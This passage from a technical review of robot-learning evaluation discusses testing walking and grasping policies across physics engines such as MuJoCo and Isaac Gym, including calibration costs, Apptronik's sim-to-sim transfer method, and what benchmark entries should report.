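Drake and Bullet are rarely used for this kind of testing. The walking workflows above all use MuJoCo as the test engine. Bullet was a test engine in the 2020 pendulum and cheetah experiments, and the Booster Lab project tests its humanoid policies in MuJoCo and then in Webots, which uses a modified version of ODE. Drake appears in this literature mainly in comparisons with recorded motion. It would be a reasonable second engine for policies trained in PhysX, but a team that already has a MuJoCo model of its robot would need a good reason to build one for Drake.

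### Dexterous hands

Research on robot hands is even more concentrated. Of the 113 methods in the survey by Abuelsamen, 35 run on Isaac Gym, and 43 use a simulator from the Isaac family or Genesis. None of the surveyed papers from before 2025 used Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim. The field is only now leaving Isaac Gym. Nine papers from 2025 used it and three used a successor, while in the incomplete data for 2026, two used it and four used a successor.

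A fault in Isaac Gym that affected grasping could therefore influence nearly a third of this literature. Real-robot tests provide some protection, and 89 of the 113 papers include one, but 19 of those don't report the number of trials.

Abuelsamen describes a rare case in which researchers ran the same grasps in two engines. *BimanGrasp*, a method for planning two-handed grasps, reported a 54% success rate in Isaac Gym. *BiDexGrasp* later repeated the grasps in MuJoCo with a lower friction coefficient and got about half that rate, with hands and objects overlapping by more than a centimetre. Lower friction alone could make many grasps slip, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the engine. Repeating the MuJoCo run at the original coefficient would have helped separate the two causes.

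### What a second engine costs

A new engine needs a model of every robot and object in the task. For a walking robot, the model may be one file, and the manufacturer often supplies it. Models of robot hands are harder to get. Abuelsamen lists 33 hands, and only four of them come with any of the 15 simulators in the survey. A benchmark with hundreds of household objects also needs collision shapes, masses and friction values for each one.

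Papers are not always a reliable guide for rebuilding a task. Abuelsamen compared papers with their released code and found eight whose values differed from the code. For a hand-rotation task, one paper listed 46 observations for the policy, while the comments in the code added up to 39. A team that ported the task from the paper could not connect the policy correctly.

Calibration adds more work. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, lists rotor inertia, joint friction, controller gains, delays and mass properties among the values a team must measure or tune. Because solvers differ, values tuned for one simulator may not work in another. According to the paper, teams therefore settle on one "validation sim" whose results they know how to relate to their robot. Once that simulator is mature, supporting another often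 takes too much engineering work. The paper calls this *simulator lock-in*.

How much calibration a second engine needs depends partly on the training method, because a policy that tolerates a range of friction values needs a less exact match in the test engine. *Too Much of a Good Thing* argues that heavy domain randomization makes policies too cautious and has given way to careful measurement. But Al-Hafez and colleagues still rely heavily on randomization for their hardware policies, although they vary sensor errors and pushes more than the robot's own properties.

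Two simulators may also be unable to run in one program because they depend on conflicting versions of drivers and libraries. This is one reason *PolySim* keeps its simulators separate.

A slow engine is a serious problem for training but hardly matters for a final test. On one G1 task, Al-Hafez and colleagues measured about 378,000 steps per second with MuJoCo Warp on a GPU and 8,300 with ordinary MuJoCo on eight processor cores. Their training runs of 153 million steps would need about 7 minutes of simulation with MuJoCo Warp and 5 hours with ordinary MuJoCo, not counting the time for learning. A test of 200 episodes, each lasting 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, needs only 200,000 steps, which ordinary MuJoCo would finish in 24 seconds.

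When a policy that uses camera images is tested in a second simulator, the lighting, shadows and colours change along with the physics. Zakka and colleagues trained an arm to pick up a small block using images of 64 by 64 pixels. They varied the lighting, colours and camera position during training, and the policy succeeded in all 12 real-world trials. Similar variation should help a policy tolerate a second simulator's images, but a failure there could still come from either the images or the contact physics.

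Testers can separate these causes by using engine B to compute the motion and copying every object's position into simulator A, which draws the images. The policy then sees familiar images while the physics changes. The reverse combination measures the effect of the images alone. This takes extra programming, but much less than making two renderers produce identical images.

### Apptronik's transfer from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo

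Apptronik found a way around lock-in for its Apollo humanoid, but the method answers a different question from cross-engine validation. *Too Much of a Good Thing* starts from a problem with large robots. Early in training, a policy sends almost random joint targets. If a robot grows by a factor $c$ in every direction, its mass grows by $c^3$ and the length of its limbs by $c$, so the stiffness $k_p$ needed to hold it up grows by about $c^4$. The available motor torque grows only by about $c^3$, which gives

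$$\frac{k_p}{\tau_{\max}} \propto c$$

A robot twice as large reaches its torque limit at half the joint error. Random targets then keep the motors at their limits, and the policy learns slowly. Lower gains make learning easier but don't suit the real robot.

The researchers therefore used two deliberately different models. The Isaac Lab version of Apollo had low gains and simple joints, with no joint friction, delay, or torque and speed limits. The MuJoCo version had high gains and the robot's full linkages, and the team had tuned it against hardware. The behaviour moved between them in stages:

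1. A policy learned to walk in Isaac Lab. At the same time, a second network learned to predict the robot's next joint positions and velocities, the positions of its body parts, and whether its feet would touch the ground.
2. The researchers froze the prediction network and used its output in MuJoCo as a moving reference.
3. A new policy trained in MuJoCo, earning reward for following that reference.
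4. The new policy ran on the real Apollo without further training.

This is transfer of a behaviour, because the policy that ran on the robot was trained in MuJoCo. Its success in MuJoCo is therefore a training score, like an Isaac Lab policy's success in Isaac Lab. The first policy was never tested directly in MuJoCo either, and such a test would have revealed little because its low-gain commands were not meant for the MuJoCo model.

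The second round of training probably removes some behaviour that works only in Isaac Lab. If the reference contains a step that MuJoCo's physics does not allow, the new policy can't copy it exactly. But the policy can also learn to exploit MuJoCo's errors during this training. An independent test would run the final policy in a third engine, or in Isaac Lab with a model that matches the calibrated one.

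Apptronik's approach is still useful because a team can try new training tools without repeating its hardware calibration. The paper reports that the walking policy worked on the robot, but it gives no success rates and doesn't compare the policy with one trained only in MuJoCo, so it is unknown how much the extra stage improved the walk.

### What a benchmark entry should report

An entry should begin with the exact engine, version and solver on each side, along with the time step, solver iterations and contact settings. A framework's name is not enough, and the ejected cans in PhysX 5.3.1 showed that the version matters too. Policy scores should be reported in as much detail as the speed tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, which list the software versions, integrator, time step, solver iterations and contact limits for each framework.

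The entry should also include the results of its parity checks. Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrate a good way to check the task code. They rebuilt two tasks from other frameworks, replayed recorded steps from the originals, and inserted the original physics results. The rebuilt code reproduced every observation, reward and termination up to rounding error. This method tests the task code separately from the engine, and a benchmark could run it automatically whenever someone adds an engine.

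Scores should form a full matrix, including policies trained in the test engine. In this invented example, policies from A score 70% in B in both cases:

| | A to A | A to B | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 92% | 70% | 72% |
| Case 2 | 92% | 70% | 93% |

Only the last column distinguishes the two cases. In case 1, policies trained in B score only slightly higher there than policies trained in A, so the task is probably harder in B or B's copy of it contains a mistake. In case 2, policies trained in B score much higher there, so the policies trained in A probably depend on A or its settings.

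The matrix needs several training seeds per row, with a score for each seed as well as the average. Twenty seeds in each of two engines means 40 training runs, or about 33 hours of computing at the 50 minutes per run that Al-Hafez and colleagues report for their motion policies on one GPU. Larger manipulation models would need far more computing, and their developers might have to use fewer seeds and report the smaller number.

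Finally, the entry should state how often the team ran the test engine during development and whether the results changed a reward, a setting or the choice of checkpoint. A team that tested in MuJoCo every night can still publish its MuJoCo score, but should label it as a development result. Organisers could make scores easier to trust by accepting frozen policies and running them in an engine that entrants can't access. They would also have to limit the number of submissions so that teams couldn't tune their policies to the hidden engine.
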